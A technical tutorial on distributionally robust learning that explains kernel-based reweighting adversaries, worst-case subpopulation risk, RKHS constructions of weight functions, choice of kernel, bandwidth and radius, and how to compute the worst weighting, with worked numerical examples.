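# Kernel-based adversaries in distributionally robust learning: construction, generalisation guarantees and comparison with neural adversaries

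## Training against reweighted data, and why the adversary must be restricted

Distributionally robust learning trains a model to perform well across a set of data distributions, not just the one that produced its training data. Most methods are framed as a game in which a learner chooses a model and an adversary then weights the training examples to make the model's weighted average loss as high as possible. The learner looks for the model that does best under the worst weighting. Researchers use this approach to protect groups that are under-represented in a dataset, and to prepare models for populations that differ from the one in the data.

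The worst risk is the largest weighted loss the adversary can reach, and it depends heavily on which weightings the adversary may use. A kernel adversary may use only weightings that vary smoothly across the data, with smoothness defined by a similarity function called a kernel. A neural adversary takes its weights from a neural network. Both limit the weightings because an unrestricted adversary fits noise, and nobody can estimate its worst risk from ordinary data.

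### From average loss to a game

Ordinary training starts from a sample of inputs and labels $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)$ and a loss $\ell(\theta;x,y)$ that measures how badly the model with parameters $\theta$ predicts $y$ from $x$. The learner minimises the plain average of the losses, so every example counts equally. That is sensible if future data look like the sample. Wen, Yu and Greiner (2014), in *Robust Learning under Uncertain Test Distributions*, give the case of clinicians who use a prognostic predictor without knowing whether their own patients resemble the patients in the training data. They replace the average with a minimax problem (leaving out a term that controls overfitting):

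$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{w\in\mathcal W}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w(x_i)\,\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i).$$

The set $\mathcal W$ contains the weight functions that the adversary may use. Each must be non-negative and average one over the data. Without the second condition, the adversary could increase the weighted loss just by scaling up all the weights.

The two conditions also make $w$ a density ratio. Let $p$ be the density of the training distribution $P$, and define $q(x)=w(x)p(x)$. Then $q$ is never negative, and it integrates to the mean of $w$ under $P$, which is one. So $q$ is the density of a new distribution $Q$, with $w=q/p$, and the weighted loss under $P$ equals the ordinary average loss under $Q$. For example, suppose 80% of the patients in a dataset are under 60. A weight of 0.5 on the younger patients and 3 on the older ones has mean $0.8\times0.5+0.2\times3=1$, and it gives a population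 in which 40% are under 60 and 60% are older. Reweighting cannot add groups that are missing from the data, such as patients over 90 if the dataset has none.

Reweighting also does not always change which model is best. Wen and colleagues prove that if one model in the learner's class is the best at every input, it stays the best under any bounded weighting the adversary chooses. Reweighting matters when the learner must accept a worse fit on some inputs to get a better fit on others. Their example is a straight line fitted to a cubic curve. A line can follow the curve closely on a short stretch in the middle but not over the whole range, so the best line depends on where the test inputs will fall.

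### Weighting inputs or weighting labels

The weight in the formula above depends only on $x$, which corresponds to covariate shift, where the distribution of inputs changes but the distribution of labels given inputs does not. A joint adversary instead uses a weight that depends on both the input and the label. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, write this weight as a density ratio $r(x,y)$, which must also be non-negative and have mean one.

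The difference lies in what each adversary can do with noise. Write $\mu(x)$ for the conditional risk, the expected loss at input $x$ averaged over the labels that could occur there. For an input-only weight,

$$\mathbb E[w(X)\,\ell(\theta;X,Y)]=\mathbb E[w(X)\,\mu(X)].$$

An input-only adversary can therefore raise the risk only by moving weight to inputs with high average loss. A joint adversary can also give more weight, at the same input, to examples whose labels are far from the prediction. Under the same limit on reweighting, the worst-case risk under a joint adversary is at least as high as under an input-only one.

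The better choice depends on the task. In *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020) defend the input-only version for tasks where a human annotator reads $x$ and assigns $y$, since the same text should get the same kind of label in every population. They are less comfortable with it for predicting whether an offender will reoffend. Income and location affect reoffending and differ between groups. If the data don't record them, the distribution of labels given the inputs also differs between groups, and an input-only worst-case risk would be too low. A narrower adversary reweights only by a few attributes, such as age and race, and averages over everything else.

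### Worst-case subpopulation risk

A natural way to restrict the adversary is to set a minimum size for the group it may single out. Given a minimum share $\alpha$, say 15%, a distribution $Q$ is an allowed subpopulation if the training population is a mixture $P=aQ+(1-a)Q'$ with $a\ge\alpha$, for some distribution $Q'$. The worst-case subpopulation risk is the largest expected loss over all such $Q$. The advantage is that no one has to name the groups in advance. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, show why that matters with a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin. Its errors vary far more across combinations of age and race than across either one alone. In that example, they set $\alpha$ to 5%, the share of the smallest racial group aged 50 or over.

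The mixture condition is the same as a cap on the density ratio. If $P$ contains at least a share $\alpha$ of $Q$, then $Q$ can be at most $1/\alpha$ times as dense as $P$ anywhere, and the converse holds too. So the adversary picks a weight between 0 and $1/\alpha$ with mean one. A Lagrange multiplier $\eta$ for the mean-one condition turns this into a problem that separates across inputs: give the full weight $1/\alpha$ wherever $\mu(x)$ exceeds $\eta$, and nothing below. The result is the dual form

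$$\sup_{Q}\ \mathbb E_{Q}[\mu(X)]=\inf_{\eta}\Big\{\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb E_P\big[(\mu(X)-\eta)_+\big]+\eta\Big\},$$

where $(\cdot)_+$ replaces negative values by zero. A search over all distributions has become a search over one number. The best $\eta$ is the $(1-\alpha)$-quantile of the conditional risk, and the whole expression is the average of the worst $\alpha$ share of it. In finance this tail average goes by the name conditional value at risk. With four equally common inputs whose conditional risks are 1, 2, 3 and 6, and $\alpha=\tfrac12$, the worst half has risk $(3+6)/2=4.5$. The dual at $\eta=3$ gives $2\times\tfrac34+3=4.5$ as well.

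The joint adversary has the same formula, with the observed loss in place of $\mu$. The formula then averages the worst $\alpha$ share of individual losses, whatever made them high.

### A minority on the left and noise on the right

Duchi and colleagues built a small regression problem that distinguishes the two adversaries. With probability 15%, the input is drawn uniformly between −1 and 0, and its label is exactly $|x|$. Otherwise, the input is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and its label is $|x|$ plus standard normal noise. The model is a line through the origin, $\hat y=\theta x$, and the loss is the absolute error. No such line can rise in both directions from the origin, so the learner has to trade accuracy on one group against accuracy on the other.

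Take the line with $\theta=1$, which is perfect for the majority apart from the noise. Its average loss is 1 on the left and $\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80$ on the right. (Duchi and colleagues present this line as the minimiser of the average loss. Under the recipe as they print it that minimiser is closer to 0.66, so $\theta=1$ serves better as a fixed model to examine.)

The conditional risk of this line is $2|x|$ on the left and a constant 0.80 on the right. An input-only adversary with $\alpha=15\%$ puts the maximum weight on every input below −0.4. Those inputs receive about 60% of its total weight, and the rest can go anywhere on the right, since all inputs there are equally hard. The worst risk is 1.16, which exceeds the left group's average of 1 because the adversary drops the easy inputs near zero. A joint adversary with the same $\alpha$ selects every example whose loss exceeds about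 1.5, which gives a worst risk of 1.89. Roughly three quarters of those examples lie on the right, where the line is as good as any predictor can be, and their losses are high because their noise was large.

The distortion carries over to training. The following values come from minimising each objective exactly for this recipe, with $\alpha=15\%$.

| What the learner minimises | Slope | Left group's loss | Right group's loss | Worst 15% by input |
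|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 1.04 |
| Worst risk, joint adversary | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 1.06 |
| Worst risk, input-only adversary | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 1.00 |

Training against the joint adversary leaves the minority slightly worse off than ordinary training does. The extra weight goes mostly to noisy points on the right, so the learner fits that side more closely.

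Classification can be worse still, because the worst risk can rank models exactly as the error rate does. With a loss of one for each error and zero otherwise, a joint adversary fills its subpopulation with errors first, so the worst risk is the error rate divided by $\alpha$ until it reaches one. At $\alpha=20\%$, a model that errs on 5% of the data has a worst risk of 0.25, and a model that errs on 10% has 0.5. Hu and colleagues prove the same ranking result for adversaries confined to an $f$-divergence ball, meaning all distributions within a set distance of $P$, where the distance depends only on the density ratio. They also show that with common training losses such as the logistic loss, a learner that can choose any model and knows the distribution exactly still ends up with the classifier that is optimal for the training distribution. They attribute this partly to the classification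 losses and partly to the width of the set of shifts.

### One label per input

The worst risk under the input-only adversary with a cap of $1/\alpha$ and no other restriction depends on $\mu(x)$, but the data give only one loss per example. This makes that adversary a problem to use in training, even though the arguments above seem to recommend it.

Suppose the inputs in the sample are all different, as they will be whenever $x$ is continuous or describes an individual person. A function of $x$ can then take any value at each sampled input, independently of the others. Since each input has a single label, weighting inputs is the same as weighting input-label pairs, so on the sample the input-only adversary is equivalent to the joint one. In the regression example with $\theta=1$, the computed worst risk will settle near 1.89 as the sample grows, while the true value is 1.16.

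Repeated labels would fix this. If several annotators label each input, the average loss over their labels approximates $\mu(x)$, and Duchi and colleagues show that the resulting estimate converges as both the number of inputs and the number of labels per input grow. This is feasible for word-similarity ratings (one dataset they use has 13 ratings per word pair) but not for patients or defendants. Li and colleagues instead fit a regression that predicts the loss from the chosen attributes, plug the prediction into the dual, and correct for the regression's error. How well the method works depends on the regression, and so on an assumption about how $\mu$ behaves between data points.

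Kernel methods put the assumption on the adversary. Duchi and colleagues start from the identity

$$\mathbb E\big[(\mu(X)-\eta)_+\big]=\sup_{h:\mathcal X\to[0,1]}\mathbb E\big[h(X)\,(\ell(\theta;X,Y)-\eta)\big],$$

in which the unobservable $\mu$ has disappeared from the right-hand side. The price is a supremum over every function from inputs to the interval $[0,1]$, and this is the class that can treat each data point separately. They therefore replace it with a smaller class, and a ball of functions in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space is one of the candidates. A smaller class can only lower the supremum, so the worst risk that comes out may understate the worst-case subpopulation risk.

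### Kernels, norms and complexity

The adversary must not be able to give very different weights to nearly identical inputs. Kernels provide a way to penalise such differences. The definitions below follow Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*.

A kernel $k(x,x')$ is a symmetric function that measures the similarity of two inputs. The Gaussian kernel with bandwidth one, $k(x,x')=\exp(-\|x-x'\|^2)$, gives 1 for identical inputs, 0.37 for inputs one unit apart and 0.02 for inputs two units apart. The Gram matrix is the table of these values for all pairs of data points. For the inputs 0, 1 and 2 it is

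$$K=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.37&0.02\\0.37&1&0.37\\0.02&0.37&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

A function counts as a kernel only if every such table is positive semidefinite, which means that $\sum_{i,j}c_ic_jk(x_i,x_j)$ is never negative, whatever the coefficients.

Fixing one argument of the kernel gives a function of the other, here a bump centred at the fixed point. The kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) consists of weighted sums of these bumps and the limits of such sums. The squared norm of a sum $f=\sum_i a_i k(\cdot,x_i)$ is $\sum_{i,j}a_ia_jk(x_i,x_j)$. For $f=2k(\cdot,0)-k(\cdot,1)$ this is $4+1-4\times0.37\approx3.5$, so the norm is about 1.9.

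The space is named after the reproducing property, which is that the value of $f$ at a point equals the inner product of $f$ with the bump at that point, $f(x)=\langle f,k(\cdot,x)\rangle$. In the example, both calculations give $f(0)=2-0.37=1.63$. Therefore $|f(x)|\le\|f\|\sqrt{k(x,x)}$, so a bound on the norm bounds the function everywhere.

The norm grows with a function's size and also with its roughness, and the roughness is what matters for the adversary. For two inputs 0.1 apart under the same Gaussian kernel, a function that gives both weight 1 needs a norm of at least about 1.0, while a function that gives one weight 2 and the other weight 0 needs a norm of at least 14. An adversary limited to a norm of, say, 3 can't single out one noisy point from its close neighbours, but it can still raise the weight of a whole region. How much roughness increases the norm depends on the kernel.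 Every function in the Gaussian kernel's space is infinitely differentiable, whereas the space of the Laplace kernel $\exp(-|x-x'|/h)$ on the line, with bandwidth $h$, includes functions with kinks.

Rademacher complexity measures how much freedom a class of functions has left. Attach a random sign $\varepsilon_i=\pm1$ to each data point, and let the class do its best to match the signs:

$$\widehat{\mathfrak R}_n(\mathcal H)=\mathbb E_\varepsilon\Big[\sup_{h\in\mathcal H}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\varepsilon_i h(x_i)\Big].$$

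The signs are noise, so a high value means that the class can fit noise; the overview article *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) explains the measure in the same way. A single fixed function has a value of zero. The class of all functions from inputs to $[0,1]$ includes a function that equals 1 on every plus sign and 0 on every minus sign, so the class has a value of one half however large the sample is. This value measures the failure described on the previous pages. A Gaussian-kernel ball of radius $R$, the set of functions with norm at most $R$, has a value of at most $R/\sqrt n$, which is 0.05 for 10,000 examples and $R=5$.

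Restricting the adversary can also introduce error by excluding shifts one cares about. For ordinary training, *Learning theory from first principles* (Bach, 2020) splits a model's excess risk into estimation error, which comes from having only a sample, and approximation error, which comes from searching a limited class. The adversary's error splits the same way. Its estimation error is the gap between the worst risk on the sample and the worst risk in the population, over the same class of weight functions. Its approximation error is the gap between the worst risk over that class and the worst risk over the shifts one cares about. Raising $R$ admits sharper shifts and so reduces approximation error, but the bound on the ball's complexity grows in proportion to $R$, which allows for more estimation error.

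## Specifying a kernel adversary

An adversary's weight function must be non-negative and average one. Functions in a kernel ball can take negative values and have any mean, so the ball alone does not define an adversary. At least four constructions meet both conditions, and they allow the adversary different shifts.

### Non-negative sums of kernel functions

Wen and colleagues build the weight function from Gaussian bumps centred at chosen points $b_1,\dots,b_J$, usually the training inputs:

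$$w(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{J}a_j\,k(b_j,x),\qquad 0\le a_j\le B,\qquad \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w(x_i)=1.$$

The bumps and coefficients are non-negative, so $w$ is non-negative everywhere, including at inputs outside the sample. Every constraint is linear in the coefficients, which makes the worst weighting easy to compute. Indicators of known groups, such as age ranges or clusters, can replace the bumps in the same formula.

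Dividing bump $j$ by its average over the data, $\bar k_j$, gives a weight function with mean one, and every $w$ in the class is a mixture of these normalised bumps. No weight can therefore exceed the largest $1/\bar k_j$, so the bandwidth determines how small a group the adversary can target. Wen and colleagues usually set the bandwidth to the average distance from an input to its $n/5$-th nearest neighbour. With this bandwidth and inputs spread evenly along a line, a bump away from the ends averages about 0.25, so its peak weight is about 4. The adversary can concentrate on a region about as wide as a bump, but it can't exclude a narrow region while keeping weight on the inputs around it, because the neighbouring bumps overlap that region.

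The cap $B$ has little effect at moderate bandwidths. Wen and colleagues set it to 5 and report that the coefficients rarely reach it. The cap matters when the bandwidth is so small that each bump covers only its own training point. Then $w(x_i)=a_i$, and the adversary can put weight 5 on any fifth of the examples. This makes it the same as the joint adversary with $\alpha=20\%$, which puts its weight on noisy examples.

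### A kernel ball with values between 0 and 1

Duchi and colleagues use functions $h$ with norm at most $R$ and values between 0 and 1. The weight is $h/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the minimum subpopulation share, and the multiplier $\eta$ in the dual formula forces $h$ to have mean $\alpha$. These are the conditions for a worst-case subpopulation plus a limit on the norm, so this form is the closest of the four to the subpopulation problem. The coefficients can be negative, so the weight can dip in places where a sum of positive bumps would stay high. In the sample version, the limits of 0 and 1 apply only at the data points, so $h$ may be negative between them.

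If the radius $R$ is too small, this adversary has no valid weighting. By the reproducing property, the mean of any $h$ in the ball is at most $R\sqrt{\mathbb E[k(X,X')]}$, where $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the training distribution. If this bound is less than $\alpha$, no $h$ in the ball has the required mean, and the dual formula goes to minus infinity as $\eta$ falls.

An implementation also needs care with the scaling of the norm. For $h=K\xi$ the squared norm is $\xi^\top K\xi$, but the paper's sample constraint is $\xi^\top K\xi/n^2\le R$, so for fixed $R$ the largest allowed norm grows in proportion to $n$.

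### One plus a centred function

A third form starts from no reweighting and adds a departure from it:

$$w(x)=1+f(x)-\mathbb E[f(X)],\qquad \|f\|\le R.$$

The weights have mean one for any $f$, and $R=0$ gives ordinary training. The weighted loss is the average loss plus the covariance between $f$ and the loss.

Subtracting the mean amounts to using a centred kernel. *Additive interaction modelling using I-priors* (2020) lists several, including the Pearson kernel for finite sets. If category $x$ has probability $p(x)$, this kernel is $1/p(x)-1$ when both inputs are $x$ and $-1$ when they differ. Its space contains every function with mean zero, and the squared norm of $w-1$ is the variance of the weights. In the earlier example, weights of 0.5 on the 80% of patients under 60 and 3 on the rest have variance $0.8\times0.25+0.2\times4=1$, so that shift has norm 1.

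The main weakness of this construction is that weights can become negative. With a Gaussian kernel, $f-\mathbb E[f]$ can be as low as about $-\sqrt2R$, so the weights are guaranteed to be non-negative only if $R\le0.71$. At $R=0.71$ no weight exceeds 2, so the adversary can't put all its weight on a group smaller than half the population. Larger radii need an explicit constraint $w(x_i)\ge0$ at every data point.

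### The logarithm of the density ratio

The last form puts the kernel function in an exponent:

$$w(x)=\frac{e^{f(x)}}{\mathbb E[e^{f(X)}]},\qquad \|f\|\le R.$$

The weights are automatically positive, and the division gives them mean one. Adil and Błasiok (2025), in *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift*, assume that the log density ratio lies in an RKHS, and use this to estimate the ratio from unlabelled data from the new population. With a limit on the RKHS norm, the same assumption defines an adversary. The assumption is natural for exponential families such as the Gaussian or Poisson distributions, where the log ratio of two members is linear in a few statistics of the input. For example, if the training inputs are standard normal and the new ones have mean $m$ and the same variance, the log ratio is $mx-m^2/2$, which lies in the RKHS of a linear kernel with a constant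 added.

With a Gaussian kernel, the log-ratio adversary gives every data point a positive weight, so at any radius it cannot represent a subpopulation that completely excludes part of the data. Any two weights differ by a factor of at most $e^{\sqrt2R}$, so at $R=1$ all weights lie between 0.24 and 4.1. The weighted loss is also no longer linear in $f$, which makes the worst weighting harder to find.

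With a linear kernel the weights have no upper limit, and a few can dominate. Liu, Fathony and Ziebart (2017), whose kernel-constrained adversary picks labels instead of weights, point out in *Kernel Robust Bias-Aware Prediction under Covariate Shift* that known guarantees for reweighting require the weights to have a finite second moment. In the Gaussian example the second moment is $e^{m^2}$. A common measure of the effective sample size is $n$ divided by this moment, so at $m=2$ a sample of 10,000 is equivalent to about 180 equally weighted examples. Adil and Błasiok's bound on the required number of samples grows with the fourth power of the second moment.

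### Shifts that a Gaussian kernel leaves out

In the first three forms, the density ratio itself must belong to the RKHS, apart from any added constant. With a Gaussian kernel, this rules out some ordinary shifts.

Functions in the Gaussian kernel's space are bounded by their norm. The density ratio for a shift in the mean of a normal distribution, $e^{mx-m^2/2}$, is unbounded on the line, so no radius is large enough to include it. The ratio is still excluded when the inputs are limited to an interval. Minh (2012), in *Further properties of Gaussian Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, describes the space exactly for any set of inputs with a non-empty interior, and it consists of the same power series as on the whole line. Every member on an interval therefore extends to a bounded function on the line, but the only power series that matches the ratio on the interval is the ratio itself, which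 is unbounded on the line.

Minh also shows that, for the kernel $\exp(-\|x-x'\|^2)$, the space contains the bump $\exp(-c\|x-b\|^2)$ if and only if $0<c<2$, and gives its norm. The result applies to a population whose mean moves while its variance shrinks, because the density ratio is then a bump. The table applies his formula to standard normal training inputs and a new population with mean 1.

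| Variance of the new inputs | Largest weight | Norm of the density ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| 0.75 | 8.5 | 11.5 |
| 0.9 | 156 | 273 |
| 1 | unbounded | not in the space |

These large weights lie mostly in regions with almost no data, so in a finite sample the adversary can still come close to a mean shift over the range of the inputs. But the norm is a poor measure of how large such a shift is, since a small change in the new population's variance can raise the norm from 11.5 to infinity. The log-ratio form with a linear kernel suits this kind of shift much better. Estimating unbounded ratios also requires its own theory, and *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) is devoted to that case.

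The condition $c>0$ excludes constant functions, including the one that leaves all weights unchanged. Dette and Zhigljavsky (2021), in *Reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces, polynomials and the classical moment problem*, extend the result to a wider family of infinitely differentiable kernels, including the Cauchy kernel $1/(1+(x-x')^2)$. On a finite sample, a Gaussian-kernel function can still equal one at every data point, but its norm may exceed the adversary's limit. For the inputs 0, 1 and 2, the smallest such norm is 1.44, so a ball of radius 1 does not contain even the uniform weighting.

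The remedy is to add the constant explicitly. *Compressed Empirical Measures (in finite dimensions)* (2022) does this by adding 1 to the kernel, which gives the uniform weighting norm 1, whereas in the centred form it has norm 0. Wen and colleagues' test for model misspecification depends on whether the constant is included, because the theorem behind it assumes that the uniform weighting lies in the interior of the adversary's set. Indicators of groups that together cover the population satisfy that assumption (for $B>1$), but a finite sum of Gaussian bumps is never exactly constant over an interval.

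Subgroups with sharp edges are also outside the Gaussian kernel's space, because its functions are continuous and the indicator of "over 60" jumps from 0 to 1. The adversary can only approximate the jump, and Dette and Zhigljavsky note that the norm of such approximations tends to infinity as they match the target at more and more points. A function that rises by 1 between two inputs a distance $d$ apart needs a norm of at least $1/\sqrt{2-2k(d)}$, where $k(d)$ is the kernel value at that distance. With bandwidth one, this bound is 7 at $d=0.1$ and 71 at $d=0.01$ for the Gaussian kernel, and 2.3 and 7.1 for the Laplace kernel. The radius therefore limits how sharp the edge of a subgroup can be, and this limit depends heavily on the kernel.

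### Choosing the inputs to weight on

An adversary that reweights by only a few attributes suits cases where nothing else will shift. Duchi and colleagues construct it by treating all the other inputs as part of the label. If the adversary uses too few attributes, it will miss a group defined by a variable it leaves out. The weights can still look smooth and moderate, so inspecting them won't reveal the problem.

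The weight can also depend on a summary $s(x)$ of the inputs. *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2026) proves that such a weighting leaves the distribution of labels unchanged both given $x$ and given $s(x)$. The paper uses the model's prediction as the summary, which reduces the adversary's problem to one dimension however many inputs there are. However, two groups with the same predictions always get the same weight, even if the model is much less accurate for one of them.

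Too many inputs cause a different problem. Suppose the inputs are independent standard normal variables and the kernel is $\exp(-\|x-x'\|^2)$. The average similarity between two random people is 0.45 with one input and 0.0003 with ten. By the reproducing property, a function in the ball with mean one needs a norm of at least $1/\sqrt{\mathbb E[k(X,X')]}$, which is 1.5 with one input and 56 with ten. A radius that allows substantial shifts in one dimension may not allow any valid weighting in ten, unless the adversary includes a separate constant term. A wider bandwidth raises the similarities but makes the adversary lose detail along every input. If age is in years and a blood marker ranges from 0 to 1, age dominates the distance, so the inputs also need a common scale or separate bandwidths.

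### Choosing the kernel and bandwidth

The Gaussian kernel is the usual choice, but *Why not to use the Gaussian kernel* (Karvonen and Oates, 2026) argues that it should never be a default. The paper is about Gaussian process regression, where the kernel leads to overconfident predictions, but two of its points also apply to adversaries. The first is that functions in the Gaussian kernel's space are analytic, so the values near any single point determine the whole function. A weight function that is exactly 1 for all patients aged 30 to 40 must then be 1 for everybody. The adversary can therefore only approximately change the weights in one region while leaving those in another alone.

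The Gaussian kernel also causes numerical problems, because its Gram matrix is close to singular and calculations that invert it amplify rounding errors. In one of Karvonen and Oates's examples, with 21 equally spaced points on the unit interval, the amplification factor is at least $10^{24}$, far beyond what standard computer arithmetic can handle. Programs avoid the failure by adding a small number to the matrix's diagonal, which changes the model. Karvonen and Oates recommend a Matérn kernel of order 3/2 or 5/2, whose functions have only a limited number of derivatives. The Laplace kernel is the Matérn kernel of order 1/2, and on a bounded interval its function space contains both constants and the mean-shift ratio.

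It is less clear that the choice of kernel changes results. Duchi and colleagues tried Gaussian, Laplacian and Matérn kernels in a simulation based on the regression problem from the previous section, and found no qualitative differences. In the one-dimensional version, the kernel adversary's excess risk stayed high even in large samples. However, this is a single simulated problem, and its worst subpopulation has a sharp edge, which is hard to represent with any of these kernels. A low-order Matérn kernel still seems the better default, since it avoids the numerical trouble and penalises sharp edges less.

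The effect of the bandwidth depends on the parametrisation. In Wen and colleagues' form, a smaller bandwidth makes the adversary stronger because the bumps can pick out smaller groups. In a ball of fixed radius, a very small bandwidth makes it weaker, because the Gram matrix approaches the identity and the squared norm becomes a sum of squares over the data points. The centred adversary can then raise the average loss by at most $R/\sqrt n$ standard deviations of the loss, which is 0.05 for $R=5$ and 10,000 examples. Bandwidth and radius therefore have to be set together, and comparing bandwidths at a fixed radius is misleading.

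In extended experiments, Wen and colleagues varied the bandwidth on real datasets and compared an ordinary linear model with one trained against the adversary. On data about liver disorders and car fuel consumption, the ordinary model had a clearly higher worst-case risk at moderate bandwidths. On the other datasets, a clear gap appeared only at small bandwidths. They explain that a strong enough adversary will concentrate on noisy points and make a linear model look bad even when the true relationship is linear. They chose a medium bandwidth for their main comparison because it separated the datasets, whereas a weaker adversary would have revealed a problem in none of them and a stronger one in all of them.

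Both failures are visible in the fitted weights. When the bumps are too wide, they are nearly flat across the data, so the weights all stay close to one and the worst risk barely exceeds the average loss. When they are too narrow, a handful of examples carry most of the weight, and their close neighbours get almost none. The effective sample size is a quick check, but a low value alone doesn't prove that the adversary is fitting noise, since a real minority also has few members. Checking whether the neighbours of the heavily weighted examples also have high losses can help distinguish the two.

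### Choosing the radius

Increasing the radius at a fixed bandwidth gives the adversary more freedom to reweight the data. When the radius is near zero, the centred and log-ratio forms reproduce ordinary training, while the capped ball contains no valid weighting. When the radius is very large, a Gaussian or Matérn kernel can fit any pattern of weights on distinct data points, so only the other constraints restrict the adversary. In the capped ball, this again produces the joint adversary.

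Choosing the radius by trying several values and keeping the one that does best on validation data does not work here, because ordinary validation data come from the training distribution. Average validation loss tends to favour a radius of zero, since ordinary training targets that average. Measuring each model's worst risk at its own radius also favours small values, because a larger ball contains the smaller one and so its worst risk is at least as high. One could score every model at a common radius, but would then have to choose that radius. Wen and colleagues make a similar point about reweighting in general, that it is hard to tell whether it helps without labelled data from the new distribution.

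Validation data can answer the narrower question of whether the sample supports a given radius. To check this, one fits the weight function on half the data and applies it to the other half. If the weighted loss on the second half falls back towards the average, the adversary was fitting noise and the radius is too large for the sample. This check becomes unreliable for strong adversaries. Wen and colleagues found that the worst risk on small held-out sets was less representative at very small bandwidths, partly because unseen noisy points can have very large losses.

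Choosing among the radii that the data support requires a view about future shifts. For known groups, that view is easy to state. With the Pearson kernel and the population in which 20% are over 60, a radius of 1 allows that share to rise to 60%, and a radius of 1.5 allows 80%. For continuous inputs, one can estimate the density ratio between two past populations, such as two hospitals or two years, and use its norm as a starting point. If unlabelled data from the new population exist, Wen and colleagues also require the weighted training inputs to match the averages of chosen features in those data. This rules out many shifts that a radius alone would allow.

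## Computing the worst weighting and training against it

How hard it is to find the worst weighting depends on the form of the adversary. A formula gives it when the weighting is one plus a centred function. For non-negative sums of bumps, sorting the bumps is enough, and for the ball with values between 0 and 1, finding it means solving a convex optimisation problem. None of these methods works for the log-ratio form, and gradient ascent may miss the worst weighting.

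### A formula for the centred form

Let $\ell$ be the vector of the $n$ losses under the current model, $\bar\ell$ their average, $K$ the Gram matrix and $H=I-\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top/n$ the centring matrix, which subtracts the average from a vector. With weights $1+f(x_i)-\bar f$, where $\bar f$ is the average of $f$ over the sample, the weighted loss is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(1+f(x_i)-\bar f\big)\ell_i=\bar\ell+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(\ell_i-\bar\ell)f(x_i).$$

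By the reproducing property, the last sum equals the inner product $\langle f,g\rangle$ with $g=\sum_i(\ell_i-\bar\ell)k(\cdot,x_i)$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits this inner product to $R\|g\|$, and $f$ reaches the limit by pointing in the same direction as $g$. Since $\|g\|^2=\ell^\top HKH\ell$, the solution is

$$\text{worst risk}=\bar\ell+\frac Rn\sqrt{\ell^\top HKH\ell},\qquad f^\star=\frac{R\,g}{\sqrt{\ell^\top HKH\ell}},\qquad w^\star=\mathbf 1+\frac{R\,HKH\ell}{\sqrt{\ell^\top HKH\ell}}.$$

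The function $g$ places a positive bump on every example with above-average loss and a negative bump on every example with below-average loss. The positive bumps in a hard region add up, while the bump of a single noisy example among easy neighbours is mostly cancelled by their negative bumps.

The optimal $f$ has norm $R$ however small the differences between the losses are, so dividing all the losses by 100 does not change the weights. Yang and colleagues replace the limit on the norm with a penalty, subtracting $\|f\|^2/(4\lambda)$ from the weighted loss. On the sample, the optimal $f$ is then $2\lambda g/n$, and the penalised loss exceeds the average loss by $\lambda\,\ell^\top HKH\ell/n^2$. With this penalty, the weights approach one as the losses become equal.

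### Four points in two clusters

Suppose four points form two distant clusters. The losses are 1 and 3 in the first cluster and both 0 in the second, so the average loss is 1 and the centred losses are $(0,2,-1,-1)$. Let $R=1$.

The first kernel has value 1 within a cluster and 0 across clusters. Multiplying the centred losses by $K$ gives $(2,2,-2,-2)$, and $\ell^\top HKH\ell=8$. The weights are $1+2/\sqrt8=1.707$ for both points in the first cluster and $1-2/\sqrt8=0.293$ for both points in the second. The worst risk is $1+\sqrt8/4=1.707$.

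When the bandwidth is so small that the Gram matrix is the identity, $\ell^\top HKH\ell=6$, the weights are 1, 1.816, 0.592 and 0.592, and the worst risk is 1.612. The adversary now raises the weight of only the point with loss 3 and leaves its neighbour at weight 1. If that loss of 3 is due to label noise, training against this adversary pushes the learner to fit the noisy label, whereas training against the first adversary still pushes it to do better on a group that is hard on average.

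A fixed radius allows less reweighting at a very small bandwidth, so the second adversary has a lower worst risk even though it is the one that concentrates on a single point. The worst risk alone is therefore not enough to tell whether an adversary is doing this.

### When the weights turn negative

The weights in the formula stay non-negative as long as

$$R\le\frac{\sqrt{\ell^\top HKH\ell}}{\max_i\,(-HKH\ell)_i}.$$

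The limit is 1.414 for the clustered kernel in the example and 2.449 for the identity. It depends on the losses, so a fixed $R$ can move from one side of the limit to the other during training.

At $R=2$ the clustered kernel gives weights of 2.414 and −0.414, and the formula returns a worst risk of 2.41. No real population made of these two clusters has a risk that high, because the harder cluster's average loss is only 2. The negative weights also distort training. If the loss on both easy points rises from 0 to 1, the value of the formula falls from 2.41 to 2.21, so the objective improves even though the model does worse on one group and no better on the other. Negative weights can also make the objective non-convex in the model's parameters, even when every individual loss is convex.

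Yang and colleagues prove for their version that the signed value is an upper bound on the value with non-negative weights. The two are equal when the optimal weights happen to be non-negative, which their condition on $\lambda$ guarantees if the optimal function has norm at most one half. A larger radius calls for the explicit constraint $w(x_i)\ge0$. Lagrange multipliers for these $n$ constraints add a non-negative amount to each loss, and the worst risk becomes

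$$\min_{u}\Big\{\bar u+\frac Rn\sqrt{u^\top HKHu}\;:\;u_i\ge\ell_i\text{ for all }i\Big\}.$$

In the example at $R=2$, the solution is $u=(1,3,2,2)$. Both clusters then average 2, the square-root term is zero, and the worst risk is 2, as expected. If the losses are convex in $\theta$, the joint problem in $\theta$ and $u$ is also convex, and a standard solver for second-order cone programmes can handle it.

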